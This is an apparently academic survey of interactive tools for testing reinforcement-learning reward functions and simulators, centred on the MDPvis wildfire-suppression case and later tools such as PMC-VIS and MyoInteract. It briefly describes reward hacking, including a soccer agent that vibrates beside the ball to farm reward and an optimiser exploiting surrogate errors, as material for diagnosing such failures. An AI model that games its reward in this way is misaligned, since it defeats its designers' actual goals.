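That choice leaves a gap in the test of whether the rewards reflect stakeholders' preferences. In 2015, McGregor and colleagues suggested checking this by looking at the reward function's parameters. The 2017 version suggests filtering to individual rollouts and examining their rewards, which is better advice because a parameter is hard to interpret without seeing which outcomes it favors. But the analyst examining the rollouts still has to guess what the homeowner would say.

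Domain experts can fix a bad parameter themselves, but they also depend on the developers to fix bugs in the code. MDPvis does not record which version of the simulator produced a set of rollouts, so after a repair the history can mix results from the old and new code. McGregor and colleagues suggest making each version of the code a selectable parameter.

### Testing by varying the parameters

Parameter space analysis means systematically varying a model's inputs, generating outputs for each setting, and studying how the inputs and outputs are related. McGregor and colleagues took the idea and its six tasks from a framework by Sedlmair and colleagues, and sorted their own 26 testing questions by task. One question from each task shows the range.

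| Task | Question | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Does the historical policy produce the historical results? | Plot simulated values as percentiles of the historical data |
| Outliers | Are the most extreme changes of state realistic? | Filter to them and open the images |
| Partition | Do two policies lead to different states in the expected way? | Generate rollouts under each and compare |
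| Optimisation | Can a person beat the optimised policy? | Edit the policy's coefficients and generate rollouts |
| Uncertainty | How sure is the policy of a particular choice? | Filter the state variables and watch the mix of actions |
| Sensitivity | Does the policy respond properly to a change in reward? | Edit the reward and re-optimise |

To test how well a simulator fits history, users can choose a quantity with a long historical record, such as forest growth, and replace each simulated value with its percentile in that record. If the simulator is faithful, a tenth of the rollouts should lie below the historical 10th percentile in every year, so the chart's 10th-percentile line should stay flat at 10. If the line moves away from 10, it shows that the simulator departs from history and when it starts to.

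McGregor and colleagues compare these checks to unit tests, the small automatic tests programmers write for their code. A programmer could automate some of these checks too, but only with the time and foresight to specify what to expect. For instance, a forester would expect a sensible policy to let more fires burn at the start and end of the season than in the dry middle. Users can check this at a glance by filtering a histogram of ignition dates by the action taken, but few people would have thought to code that check before seeing the chart.

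McGregor and colleagues argue that people probably shouldn't rely on a policy in the real world if it isn't stable under small changes to the reward. But a correct optimiser may still produce an unstable policy, because the optimal policy can change abruptly wherever two policies tie. The instability shows that the stated reward barely distinguishes two policies that may differ a great deal in other ways, so the designer has good reason to look at both before choosing.

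### Raising the price of timber

McGregor and colleagues use invented charts to show how a user can test the optimiser by editing the reward. The user starts with a landscape of trees whose timber is nearly worthless. Firefighting costs money and saves almost nothing of value, so the optimised policy should let every fire burn. The user then edits the reward so that harvests are worth billions of dollars, presses the optimise button, generates new rollouts and looks at the chart of suppression decisions. The new policy should suppress more fires, and if it hasn't changed, there is probably a bug.

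An optimal policy can stay the same over a wide range of weights, so a small rise in the timber price might change nothing even if all the software were working. A very large rise should change the policy, but the input box has to accept it, and `initialize` supplies a maximum for every parameter. If a developer caps the timber price at a plausible figure to protect users from unrealistic settings, this test becomes impossible.

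The test also assumes dynamics in which suppressing fires leaves more timber to harvest. Suppose that suppressing every fire yields 100 units of timber and costs 50, while letting everything burn yields 60 units and costs nothing. At a price of $v$ per unit, the returns are $100v - 50$ and $60v$, so suppression has the higher return once $v$ exceeds 1.25. But if the harvest is 100 units either way, the returns are $100v - 50$ and $100v$, and suppression has the lower return at every price. A perfect optimiser would then fail the test. McGregor and colleagues found something close to this when they examined the actual wildfire simulator.

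### The wildfire case study

The simulator combined models of fire spread, tree growth, weather, firefighting and harvesting. Forestry economists who had formulated the problem examined the simulator in their first sessions with MDPvis, together with the computer science student who had written the tool. The economists were co-authors of the papers and had advised on the tool's design throughout, and McGregor and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same bugs the economists would have found with their old scripts, or how long that would have taken. The users reported that MDPvis was "greatly accelerating" their testing, but they had a stake in the tool. Their bug reports are more credible because each bug has a specific symptom on a chart.

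One concerned the shape of the fires, which weren't spreading east or south from where they started. The economists noticed this when they filtered the rollouts to the most extreme fires and opened the maps, where a large fire had a conspicuously straight edge. Small fires in ordinary rollouts had the same fault, but rectangular simulated timber harvests hid their outlines, so a user who opened a few rollouts at random could easily have missed it.

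Another bug appeared in a comparison of a policy that suppressed every fire with one that let every fire burn. The chart of suppression decisions correctly showed a constant difference of 1. The chart of ignition dates should have shown no difference, since lightning doesn't depend on firefighting policy, but it showed small ones. The simulator drew its weather from a random number generator that started from the same seed in both runs, so McGregor and colleagues concluded that the simulator called the generator differently depending on the action.

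A seeded generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers. Suppose the simulator uses one number per fire to set the weather and, whenever crews are sent out, another to decide whether they succeed. Once one policy suppresses a fire that the other lets burn, later weather events take different numbers from the sequence under each policy. The two policies then face different weather, so part of the difference in their returns is due to luck. McGregor and colleagues note that a manager could in effect choose the weather by trying policies until one drew good conditions. An automatic optimiser that reuses the same seeds could do the same. Giving the weather its own generator would prevent this.

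The optimiser's policies beat simple baselines, but the economists could easily improve them by editing the coefficients in the policy panel. If small manual edits raise the return, the optimiser hasn't even reached a local optimum. While optimising over increasingly long rollouts, the group then hit a division by zero in the code for importance sampling, a method that reweights rollouts from one policy to estimate the return of another. They hypothesised that this error explained the optimiser's other odd results.

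None of these three bugs was in the reward. A designer who disliked the optimised policies and adjusted the timber price in the reward would have been compensating for a broken fire model, chance differences in the weather and a search that stopped too early.

### Why letting everything burn scored higher

Foresters suppress the vast majority of wildfires, so the economists ran a suppress-all policy as a baseline. The let-burn-all policy had a higher expected return than this baseline. In 2015, McGregor and colleagues left open whether the models gave the wrong weight to the effects of suppression or the opposite of current practice was better.

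By 2017 the economists had traced it to the harvest rule by filtering to the rollouts with outlier fires. The simulator caps each harvest at a level that depends on how fast the trees are growing. Large fires allow very rapid regrowth, which raises the cap and with it the harvest reward. The economists also found that harvests were about the same under every policy, except in landscapes dominated by old forest that had stopped growing. In the other landscapes, suppression costs money and brings in no extra timber. The two findings apply to different landscapes, but let-burn-all comes out ahead in both.

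Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle whether anything is wrong, and the same chart is compatible with three conclusions.

The reward may be faulty. If it counts only timber and suppression spending, as the live page describes, then burnt houses and smoke over a town don't lower it. A manager who cares about those things would reject the let-burn-all policy, and the fix would be to add a reward term for them.

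The model may be faulty instead. If real harvests don't rise with regrowth after a fire, simulated fires produce income that no forester would receive. Designers could then correct the harvest rule and leave the reward function unchanged.

But the preference for letting fires burn may also be correct. After using MDPvis with other simulators of US federal land, McGregor and colleagues decided that this preference was faithful to the real trade-offs there. They wrote that they would have to switch to privately managed land or study policies under different harvest levels to find an interesting research question. In the conclusion of the same 2017 paper, however, they describe the behaviour as either a bug or a sign that real policies are far from optimal.

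An editing tool can help test whether this result depends on the growth cap. If the simulator exposes the harvest level as a parameter, the user can hold it fixed, re-optimise, and see whether letting fires burn is still the better policy. If it is, the result didn't need the cap. If suppression is better, whether to trust the original result depends on whether the cap is realistic, which no edit inside the simulator can establish. Agreement with other simulators is weaker evidence than it seems if they share the same harvest rule. A record of what federal foresters harvested after large fires would be a better check.

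### PMC-VIS and exact models

In *PMC-VIS*, Korn, Méndez and colleagues (2023) criticise MDPvis for showing neither individual decisions nor the model itself, which they think makes it too abstract for understanding how a model behaves. This criticism is partly fair, because an MDPvis user can see which action a policy took and open an image of the result, but can't see the other available actions or where each would probably have led.

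PMC-VIS displays this. It relies on probabilistic model checking, a technique from software verification that takes a complete description of an MDP and computes quantities such as the probability of a failure or the expected total cost from every reachable state. PMC-VIS uses the program PRISM to compute them. It draws the MDP as a graph, with rectangles for states and small circles for actions. Solid lines mark the actions that an optimal policy would take for the chosen quantity, and dashed lines mark the alternatives. The graph starts with a few states and the user expands it gradually, because the full graph would be too large to read.

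A parallel coordinates plot beside the graph has one axis per quantity and shows each state as a line crossing all the axes. In an example about assigning tasks to servers, the model has 93,588 states, of which 84 are possible starting configurations. The user selects the configurations whose best probability of finishing every task is close to 1, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest energy use, which leaves three. The user can see which configurations do well on both reliability and energy without setting a weight between them.

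The two tools are suited to different problems. PRISM computes probabilities over the whole model, so it accounts for rare disasters that a sample could miss. If a catastrophe occurs in one rollout in a thousand, a user of MDPvis with 200 rollouts has an 82% chance of never seeing it, whereas PRISM would report a probability of 0.001. But the user has to ask for that probability, and the MDP has to be small enough to build in full. Korn and colleagues report smooth browsing with a model of about ten million states. That is large for this technique but far too small for a landscape with a few dozen plots that can burn independently, since 30 plots, each burnt or unburnt, already give about a billion combinations.

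In 2023, Korn and colleagues described PMC-VIS mainly as a tool for exploring a model, and demonstrated it through usage scenarios. It has since become more of an editing tool. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) describes an interactive editor for the PRISM model and adds scores for how responsible each state, action or module is for an outcome. TU Dresden's *pmc-vis* page shows an editor that annotates the model's code according to the states the user selects in the graph. PRISM models can include reward functions, so a user who can edit the code could write a new reward term, which the numerical boxes of MDPvis don't allow.

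### Later editing tools

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) brought the editing approach to human-computer interaction, where researchers train simulated people with realistic muscles and joints to reach for buttons and targets. Designers can use these simulations to estimate how tiring a layout is before recruiting anyone. Running such an experiment used to require editing configuration files and Python scripts, then training for 12 to 48 hours. With MyoInteract, the designer arranges the targets in a graphical interface, adjusts a suggested reward function, and trains a policy in under an hour on a graphics processor.

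MyoInteract's displays address the same ambiguity as the soccer player's vibrating. Bhattarai and colleagues note that if the simulated person's success rate stalls at 70%, a target may be out of reach, the reward may be wrong, or training may have been too short. MyoInteract therefore plots each reward term and each target's success rate separately during training, which can show, for example, that the simulated person cannot reach the fourth target in a sequence. After training, it produces videos, because jerky movement or an unnatural posture may not affect any of the numbers.

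MyoInteract also restricts its sliders to valid ranges and its targets to plausible positions. This helps novices avoid wasted runs, but it also rules out deliberately extreme settings, like timber worth billions, that a tester might want.

Bhattarai and colleagues held a workshop with 12 interaction designers and found that people new to this kind of simulation could set up, train and assess a simulated user in a single session. This is better evidence of usability than the wildfire sessions provide, but it does not show whether novices would recognise a misspecified reward.

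In *EvoRS* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, an AI program rather than a person uses the editing interface. One set of read-only tools lets the program inspect recent rollouts and see how the current reward scored them. Another set lets it edit the reward, which is a graph of connected scoring steps. The software tries each edit on a copy and rejects it if the graph would be invalid, for instance because two steps depend on each other. The soccer player's reward for touching the ball would pass these checks, because they test only whether a reward is well formed.

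## Recomputing policies fast enough for interactive use

MDPvis has a button for optimising a new policy, but on the wildfire problem nobody could have waited for the result. The simulator takes up to 7 hours to produce one 100-year rollout, and an optimiser needs many rollouts for every policy it tries. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, set out four requirements for a tool that would let timber companies, home owners and biologists try their own reward functions on the same forest:

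- Modifiability: users can change the reward function to represent different interests.
- Automatic optimisation: users can compute a policy for the new reward without a machine learning researcher.
- Visualisation: users can explore how the forest develops under that policy.
- Interactivity: all of this runs at interactive speed.

By their account, MDPvis already met the requirements for modifiability and visualisation. But it relied on an outside optimiser, and even a good one would have been too slow with this simulator. They therefore added the search algorithm SMAC and a surrogate model, a fast approximation used in place of the simulator.

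The simulator covers part of the Deschutes National Forest in eastern Oregon, divided into about a million pixels with 13 state variables each. It uses FARSITE, a detailed program, to simulate how each fire spreads. In *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*, a companion paper on the surrogate, McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) considered writing a faster simulator but thought validating it could easily take more time than the new simulator would save. Fitting equations to the existing simulator's output would also have taken a major modelling effort, so they decided to reuse recorded output.

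### Stitching old rollouts into new ones

The method they built on is Model-Free Monte Carlo (MFMC), from Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation*. A developer first runs the slow simulator under a set of seed policies and stores every step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. To simulate a new policy, the algorithm then works as follows:

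1. Look up the action that the new policy takes in the current state.
2. Find the record whose state and action are closest to this pair.
3. Copy that record's reward and next state into the new rollout.
4. Delete the record so that no later step can reuse it, and repeat from the copied state.

Fonteneau and colleagues call the results "broken trajectories" because each step starts in a slightly different state from the one where the previous step ended. The average return over several of them estimates the policy's expected return. Every step is simulator output, so a visual tool can still show a simulated map for each year.

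MFMC breaks down when the state has many variables, because distances become less informative and the number of seed rollouts needed grows exponentially. For wildfire, the algorithm would need a record with a similar forest, wind and rain, and a lightning strike in a similar place.

The variant that McGregor and colleagues devised, MFMCi, removes most of this burden. It splits the state into the landscape $x$ and the conditions $w$, meaning the weather and the ignition point. Nothing the manager does affects $w$, and the simulator draws it afresh for each fire, so

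$$P(x', w' \mid x, w, a) = P(w')\,P(x' \mid x, w, a)$$

The algorithm can therefore use any recorded weather and has to match only the landscape. It compares seven summary features, such as canopy height and the number of high-fuel pixels, and requires the year to match exactly. The new rollout then takes its weather from the matching record.

The new policy has to respond to the recorded weather, and it may choose a different action from the seed policy. The algorithm could keep searching until it finds a record whose action matches the new policy's choice, but this biases the simulated weather. Suppose two records have landscapes close to the current one, one on a windy day and one on a calm day, and the seed policy let the fire burn in both. The new policy suppresses fires only when it is windy. The algorithm can't use the windy record, because the new policy would suppress that fire and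 the record shows it burning, so it takes the calm one. Over many steps, the simulated weather is calmer than the real weather.

McGregor and colleagues avoid this by storing the outcome of every action. At each fire in a seed rollout, the simulator computes the result with and without suppression, using the same landscape and weather. The rollout continues from the action its policy chose, but the database keeps both results. The algorithm can now accept the windy record and look up what suppression would have done, so the choice of action no longer affects which weather it uses.

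The database was computed in advance from 360 seed policies, with one rollout each. Each rollout takes up to 7 hours, so running them all on a single processor would take up to 105 days, not counting the extra simulation of the actions not taken. The rollouts are independent, so a cluster can run them in parallel.

### What the error depends on

McGregor and colleagues adapt a bound from Fonteneau's group on the estimate's bias, the gap between its average value and the true expected return:

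$$|\text{bias}| \le C\,\alpha, \qquad C = L_R \sum_{b=0}^{h-1} \sum_{j=0}^{h-b-1} L_f^{\,j}$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps, and $L_R$ limits how much the reward can differ between similar landscapes. $L_f$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two landscapes. Rollouts can use each record only once, so 30 rollouts of 100 steps use 3,000 records. The sparsity of the database, $\alpha$, is then the greatest possible distance from a landscape to its 3,000th nearest record.

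Over a century, $C$ depends heavily on $L_f$. It is about 910 times $L_R$ if differences shrink by a tenth at each step, 5,050 times if they stay the same size, and about 1.5 million times if they grow by a tenth. The error would stay small if forests grow back towards a similar condition, but it would be larger if a slight difference in fuel decides whether a fire crosses a ridge.

The bound for the original MFMC also includes a constant for how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. No finite constant exists for a policy that switches from letting fires burn to suppressing them at an exact threshold. MFMCi drops the constant because its database always contains the policy's exact action.

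Even so, the bound can't guarantee that the wildfire surrogate is accurate. It assumes records from throughout the space of possible landscapes, which McGregor and colleagues say is impossible here. The proof also treats the actions as continuous, although the manager has only two. The researchers therefore also tested the surrogate directly.

All the seed policies based their decisions on the weather and the date. The tests used three target policies, one that worked the same way and two that were quite different. For each target, the researchers compared the median lines on MDPvis fan charts with those from 30 rollouts of the full simulator, across 20 variables such as burnt area and timber harvest.

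The target policy that also used weather and date was easy to evaluate. Even seed rollouts picked at random gave accurate medians, so this result is weak evidence of how well the stitching works. Another target policy suppressed every fire that started in the top half of the map and let the rest burn, as a manager might if that half contained houses. The original MFMC did not improve on this target as the database grew, but MFMCi became accurate. Storing both outcomes reduced the error with fewer records, although the biased version caught up at about 40,000.

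The remaining target policy suppressed fires once 30% of the landscape had high fuel. It let everything burn for about seven years and then suppressed everything. The biased version did better here because it had to match actions, which forced it to jump to a seed rollout that also suppressed fires. With both outcomes stored, the algorithm can stay too close to one seed rollout. Suppose that rollout let its fires burn, and the new policy suppresses one of them. The forest is now slightly denser, but the closest record for the following year may still be the next step of the same rollout, where the fire did burn. The algorithm then continues from that thinner forest and loses the extra fuel. If this happens every year, the simulated forest never becomes as dense as decades of suppression should make it.

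This error would make suppression look safer than it is, because fuel build-up is one of its main long-term drawbacks. The medians also don't measure how well the surrogate reproduces rare, very large fires. MFMCi only replays stored steps, so no fire in a stitched rollout can be larger than the largest in the database.

### How SMAC searches for a policy

The surrogate estimates the value of any policy the user gives it, but it doesn't generate policies. To find them, McGregor and colleagues used an optimiser that searches only decision trees a forester can read. Each tree branches on whether rain or snow will end the fire within 8 days, how many pixels have high fuel, how dry the fuel is, and whether the date is close to the start or end of the fire season. They fixed the 8-day limit after talking to land managers. The other three criteria have 2, 4 and 8 thresholds respectively, because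 the threshold can differ on each branch, and the optimiser adjusts all 14.

A method that follows gradients would work poorly on these trees because a small change to a threshold often changes no decisions, and then another small change alters several. *Simultaneous Perturbation Algorithms for Batch Off-Policy Search* (2014) had combined MFMC estimates with a search that perturbs a policy's parameters, but McGregor and colleagues chose SMAC, which needs no gradients.

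SMAC fits a random forest to the policies it has tried and their estimated values. The forest is a collection of ten decision trees that each predict a number. These trees are separate from the one that defines a fire policy. Given 14 thresholds, each tree finds the most similar policies tried so far. The mean of those policies' values gives a prediction $\mu$, and their variance gives an uncertainty $\sigma^2$.

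The next policy to try should either have a high predicted value or be uncertain enough that it might turn out very good. Expected improvement combines the two. If $f_{\max}$ is the best value known so far, then

$$EI = \sigma\left[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best value so far is 100. A policy with a predicted value of 98 and a $\sigma$ of 1 has an expected improvement of about 0.008. Another with a prediction of only 90 but a $\sigma$ of 10 has an expected improvement of 0.83, so it is a much better use of the next evaluation. SMAC actually uses the expected square of the improvement, which favours uncertain policies even more.

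In each round, SMAC generates 10,000 random policies and adds 10 found by searching near the best ones so far. It evaluates the five highest-scoring policies and five others chosen at random, then refits the forest. Each evaluation uses 30 stitched rollouts, so a round uses 300. Running 300 rollouts on the full simulator instead could take 2,100 hours of computing.

Bayesian optimisation, a more common method for searches in which each trial is slow, usually models the values with a Gaussian process. Someone must choose a function describing how smoothly the values vary, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of policies tried. SMAC makes no assumption about smoothness, which suits a tool where the user may replace the reward function at any moment. McGregor and colleagues say the combined system runs at interactive speeds, but they do not report how long a search takes.

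### Four reward functions for one forest

McGregor and colleagues combined five reward components in different ways to represent four constituencies. Two of the components are suppression costs and timber revenue. The other three, ecology, air quality and recreation, have no market price. The ecology component penalises the squared difference between the forest's vegetation and an official restoration target. The air quality component penalises each smoky day. The recreation component penalises the squared difference between the forest's vegetation and the open stands of old ponderosa pine that hikers and campers prefer.

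| Constituency | Components counted | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | all five | lets most fires burn |
| Politics | all except suppression costs | lets most fires burn |
| Timber | suppression costs and timber revenue | lets most fires burn |
| Home owners | air quality and recreation | suppresses about 80% |

"Politics" represents a decision maker who doesn't have to pay for firefighting and so has less reason to let fires burn. The ecology component still favours burning because decades of suppression have left far more vegetation than the restoration target. The timber policy lets fires burn because the simulator's harvest rule raises harvests after large fires.

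McGregor and colleagues note that optimising any single component tends to produce a trivial policy of suppressing every fire or none. The home owners' reward avoids this because its two parts conflict. Reducing smoke favours putting out every fire, but occasional low-intensity fires clear the undergrowth and leave the old pines standing. The best policy SMAC found for this reward lets about a fifth of fires burn.

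McGregor and colleagues conclude from the similar policies that timber and political interests largely coincide, but this holds only for these weights. The composite reward is an unweighted sum of components in different units, so the designer has in effect still chosen weights. Rescaling the ecology penalty by a factor of ten could change the politics policy without any change in what the politician values. Researchers also wrote the reward functions on behalf of the four groups, and no home owner or timber company changed a weight and responded to the result.

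McGregor and colleagues then ran each optimised policy at least 50 times on the full simulator, along with policies that suppress all fires or none. The surrogate overestimated the return in every case, but each estimate fell within the interquartile range (the middle half) of the full simulator's returns. They take this as confirmation that the estimates are accurate.

This is a weak test of accuracy because the interquartile range measures how much single rollouts vary, while the surrogate was estimating their mean. If returns are normally distributed, the top of the range is about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of fifty rollouts has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, so an estimate could be more than four standard errors too high and still fall within the range.

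The comparison between policies is more useful for choosing one. The optimised policy was clearly better than all the others only under the home owners' reward. For the other three constituencies, 50 rollouts were too few to show which policy was best, perhaps because the leading policies all let most fires burn.

### What a surrogate can hide

McGregor and colleagues expected the overestimates, because an optimiser that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Suppose SMAC tries 200 equally good policies, and each estimate is the mean of 30 rollouts with independent errors. The highest estimate will be too high by about half the standard deviation of a single rollout's return. An overestimate of that size would still fall inside the interquartile range, so noise alone could explain the pattern they found. The published MFMCi procedure contains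 no random draws, so running the same query again would probably return the same overestimate.

Systematic errors are more worrying than noise. The surrogate's return is a proxy for the simulator's, and a stronger search will find more policies that score well only on the proxy. For example, if stitching loses the fuel that suppression leaves behind, an optimiser will favour suppression. The home owners' policy was most exposed to this error, and its performance held up on the full simulator.

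Checking only the policies the optimiser selects can't reveal good policies that the surrogate scored too low. The optimiser discards those early, so nobody runs them on the full simulator. They are most likely to be policies that lead to landscapes the seed policies never reached. A developer could look for them by also running a few rejected policies on the full simulator and adding the new rollouts to the database.

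The surrogate also makes some edits much faster than others. A user can change the weight on timber and re-optimise without any new simulation, because the stored records still describe what happened to the forest. The user can even add a reward term if the records contain the variable it needs. But changing the dynamics makes the records out of date, so a user who wanted to hold the harvest level fixed, to see whether letting fires burn is still the better policy, would have to rebuild the whole database. The tool is therefore slowest for the edits a user needs to tell a faulty reward from a faulty model.

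### Faster simulators

Researchers can now also run thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. In *JaxWildfire*, Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) present a wildfire simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than PyTorchFire, which also uses graphics processors. They consider FARSITE too computationally demanding for reinforcement learning, which can require millions of interactions with the simulator.

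JaxWildfire gains speed partly by using a simpler model. It divides the landscape into a grid of cells, each of which catches fire with a probability that depends on its burning neighbours, wind, slope and vegetation. Calibrated on a real fire from 2020, JaxWildfire matched the burnt area slightly better than PyTorchFire did. But a burnt cell never grows back, so the model can't show how a century of suppression changes a forest. Çakır and colleagues trained an agent only on an invented 20-by-20 grid, where it learned to put out a single fire with an air tanker. The simulator is fast enough for interactive experiments on fighting one fire, but it doesn't address the Forest Service's question about which fires to fight.

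Faster hardware has let researchers keep more of the original model when simulating people. MyoInteract trains a simulated arm with 26 muscles by running 1,024 copies of the simulation in parallel. Bhattarai and colleagues compared it with an earlier framework, User-in-the-Box, on a task of pointing at ten targets in a row, using the same type of graphics processor for all runs.

| Version | Training steps | Average time |
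|---|---|---|
| User-in-the-Box | 42.9 million | 6.9 hours |
| MyoInteract, replicating the earlier task closely | 7.4 million | 10 minutes |
| MyoInteract, default settings | 34.9 million | 36 minutes |

The 10-minute version is about 40 times faster than User-in-the-Box, but only part of that comes from the hardware. It completes about seven times as many steps per hour and needs about a sixth as many. It probably needs fewer steps partly because the simulated person receives the target's position directly instead of working it out from an image. A designer would normally use the default version, since it also handles button presses and other sequences. That version takes 36 minutes a run, so a designer could test 13 reward functions in an eight-hour day instead of one.

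The reward in MyoInteract has four terms: the distance to the targets, a bonus for each target reached, a bonus for finishing the whole task, and a penalty for muscular effort. The user sets a weight for each, and the interface immediately updates the displayed equation. Tooltips show the smallest and largest values each term can take in the current task. These ranges help users choose weights, because the effect of a weight of 10 depends on whether the term reaches 1 or 1,000.

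In the published screenshots, the weights are 1 for distance, 10 for finishing and 0 for both the target bonus and effort, so the reward does not penalise the simulated person's muscle effort. A designer who wants to know which layout is less tiring should probably raise the effort weight first, but too high a weight can make the simulated person ignore the task. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need careful tuning and that a poor balance can produce unintended behaviour.

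Their workshop lasted two hours. Of the 12 participants, eight were novices in reinforcement learning, three were intermediate and one was an expert. After a 20-minute tutorial, each had 15 minutes to design a task and start training. Training took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants then spent about 5 minutes looking at the plots and videos. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

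| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| It was easy to define and set up a task | 3.58 |
| It was easy to train a simulated user | 3.75 |
| It was easy to monitor the training | 3.42 |
| It was easy to assess the trained policy | 3.75 |

These are moderately good scores for a first use, though the study didn't compare the tool with another. Eight participants said the policy met their expectations. Several suggested changing the reward weights, for instance to make the movements less jerky.

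Each workshop participant trained one policy and then described what they would change next, but none got to try those changes during the study. The study therefore did not measure whether people's second and third reward functions improve on their first, although faster iteration is the main reason for reducing the training time.

The participants' requests suggest that half an hour still feels slow. One wanted to change parameters during training, and another asked to preview how an edit would affect the outcome. MyoInteract trains from scratch after every edit, and Bhattarai and colleagues propose starting from an earlier policy instead. A developer can also train one policy in advance for many reward weights, so moving a slider requires no new training.

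## Displays of what a trained policy does and why

Once a tool can compute a new policy in minutes, the slow step is finding out what that policy does. Nobody can watch a policy act in every possible state, so researchers have built displays that summarise its behaviour, most of them between 2018 and 2021. Researchers designed these mainly to find faults in training or explain an agent's decisions, and they are less dependable when training has gone well but the reward is wrong.

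### Failed learning and a wrong reward learned well

A policy can behave badly because the optimiser failed or because the policy learned a wrong reward well. In the first case, some other policy earns clearly more under the same reward, and the designer should change the training. In the second case, no other policy earns much more, and further training only makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable.

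Many of the usual diagnostics come from the agent's action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. After each step, a common kind of algorithm compares its estimate with the reward $r$ it received and the value of the state $s'$ it reached:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

This difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Suppose the vibrating soccer player earns 1 point per step by touching the ball and never stops. With $\gamma = 0.99$, vibrating is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An agent that has learned this value has a TD error of $1 + 0.99 \times 100 - 100 = 0$. Its value estimate is high and accurate and its reward curve is smooth, even though it isn't playing soccer.

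| Reading | Training is unstable | Training settled on a poor policy | Agent learned a wrong reward well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | often large or erratic | small in the states it visits | small |
| Estimated values and actual returns | often disagree | agree | agree |
| Reward curve | jagged or collapsing | flat | flat |
| Another policy earns much more | yes | yes | no |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row, which a designer can't fill in from a plot of a single training run. That row requires a second policy for comparison, such as a handwritten one or one found by a longer search.

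### Linked plots of states, actions, rewards and errors

*Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) described a prototype that shows several such readings side by side. The fuller version, presented in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020), loads a saved policy and runs a chosen number of rollouts. Line plots show the state, action and reward at each step, and hovering over a step shows an image of that moment. The image helps because an agent's observations can be hard to read. For a swinging pendulum, for instance, the agent receives a speed and the sine and cosine of an angle.

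Vizarel also plots the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which some algorithms learn. Each step is a dot, and steps with larger TD errors have bigger dots. The user can draw a loop around some dots to see the distribution of their actions or rewards, or open the rollout that a dot came from. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so neighbouring dots may represent quite different states.

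Deshpande and colleagues use HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as their worked example. The TD error varies a lot, which they interpret as a sign that the agent overestimates its action values. They recommend algorithms known to reduce overestimation, but don't retrain the agent to check. Randomness in the environment can also make the error vary. If a step's reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, a perfectly trained agent still has an error of +1 or -1 every time.

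They suggest that plotting each reward term separately could help designers avoid reward hacking, but the example doesn't test this.

*RLInspect*, from 2024, collects data throughout training and produces a report of interactive plots. It follows the agent's decisions in a fixed set of states and measures how much they change from one update to the next. It also computes a confidence score,

$$\text{confidence}(s) = 1 - \text{entropy}(\pi(s))$$

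where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, from 0 for a single certain choice to 1 for an even spread. For agents that learn action values, RLInspect first converts the values into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$.

That conversion makes the score depend on the scale of the reward. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, the confidence is 0.16. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the values to 100 and 90 and raises the confidence to 0.999, although the optimal policy hasn't changed. If an agent's values settle at 10 and 9, its confidence stays at 0.16, even though the paper argues that confidence approaches 1 as training converges. A designer should therefore not compare confidence scores before and after editing reward weights.

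The demonstration uses CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Confidence drops from about episode 650, the policy starts changing more between updates, and rewards become more volatile. The paper attributes these changes to vanishing gradients, meaning that the signals that adjust the neural network shrink almost to zero. But the plots show vanishing gradients in episodes 666 to 672, after the changes began, so they could be a consequence of the changes.

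RLInspect's measures can show that learning has become unstable, but they would not reveal a problem with a soccer agent that taps the ball 300 times in every episode, because its decisions would be settled and show no volatility.

High values can still be useful evidence if the designer looks at where they occur. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes listing local maxima, which are states with values at least as high as those of any possible next state, because they may reveal what the agent has learned to prefer. For the soccer player, those states would be beside the ball, wherever it lay, rather than near the goal.

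*UNIPO* (2026) uses linked views to explain the algorithms that fine-tune language models. The views connect training curves to the calculation for each token (a word or part of one).

### Answers to "why", "why not" and "when"

With linked plots, users have to work out for themselves what governs a decision. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a tool that answers questions about the decision directly. It needs a list of states described by readable features, along with the action the policy takes in each state and the action values.

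PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree that predicts the agent's action from the features. To answer "Why this action?", it follows the state's path through the tree and displays the conditions along it. For "Why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the conditions for both states. For "When does the agent do this?", it shows the three rules for that action that cover the most states. The trees matched the policies in at least 99% of states. Mishra and colleagues overfitted the trees on purpose because they only had to describe a known list of states.

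In one PolicyExplainer example, a robot collects two boxes. It can carry both at once, but it never picks up the second before delivering the first. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for picking up a box, 350 for dropping one off, and 500 for finishing. If a user asks when the robot picks up a box, PolicyExplainer shows that the robot does so only when its hands are empty.

This rule is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the robot makes two trips. If the robot earns 350 points for each box, carrying both at once earns the same rewards in fewer steps, so the robot has failed to learn the best policy. If it earns 350 points for each delivery, two trips earn an extra 350 points, and the problem is in the reward function. The action values drop only slightly for picking up the second box, but they should drop sharply if doing so loses a 350-point delivery. This suggests that the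 robot failed to learn the best policy, perhaps because it estimated its values with a simple weighted sum of features.

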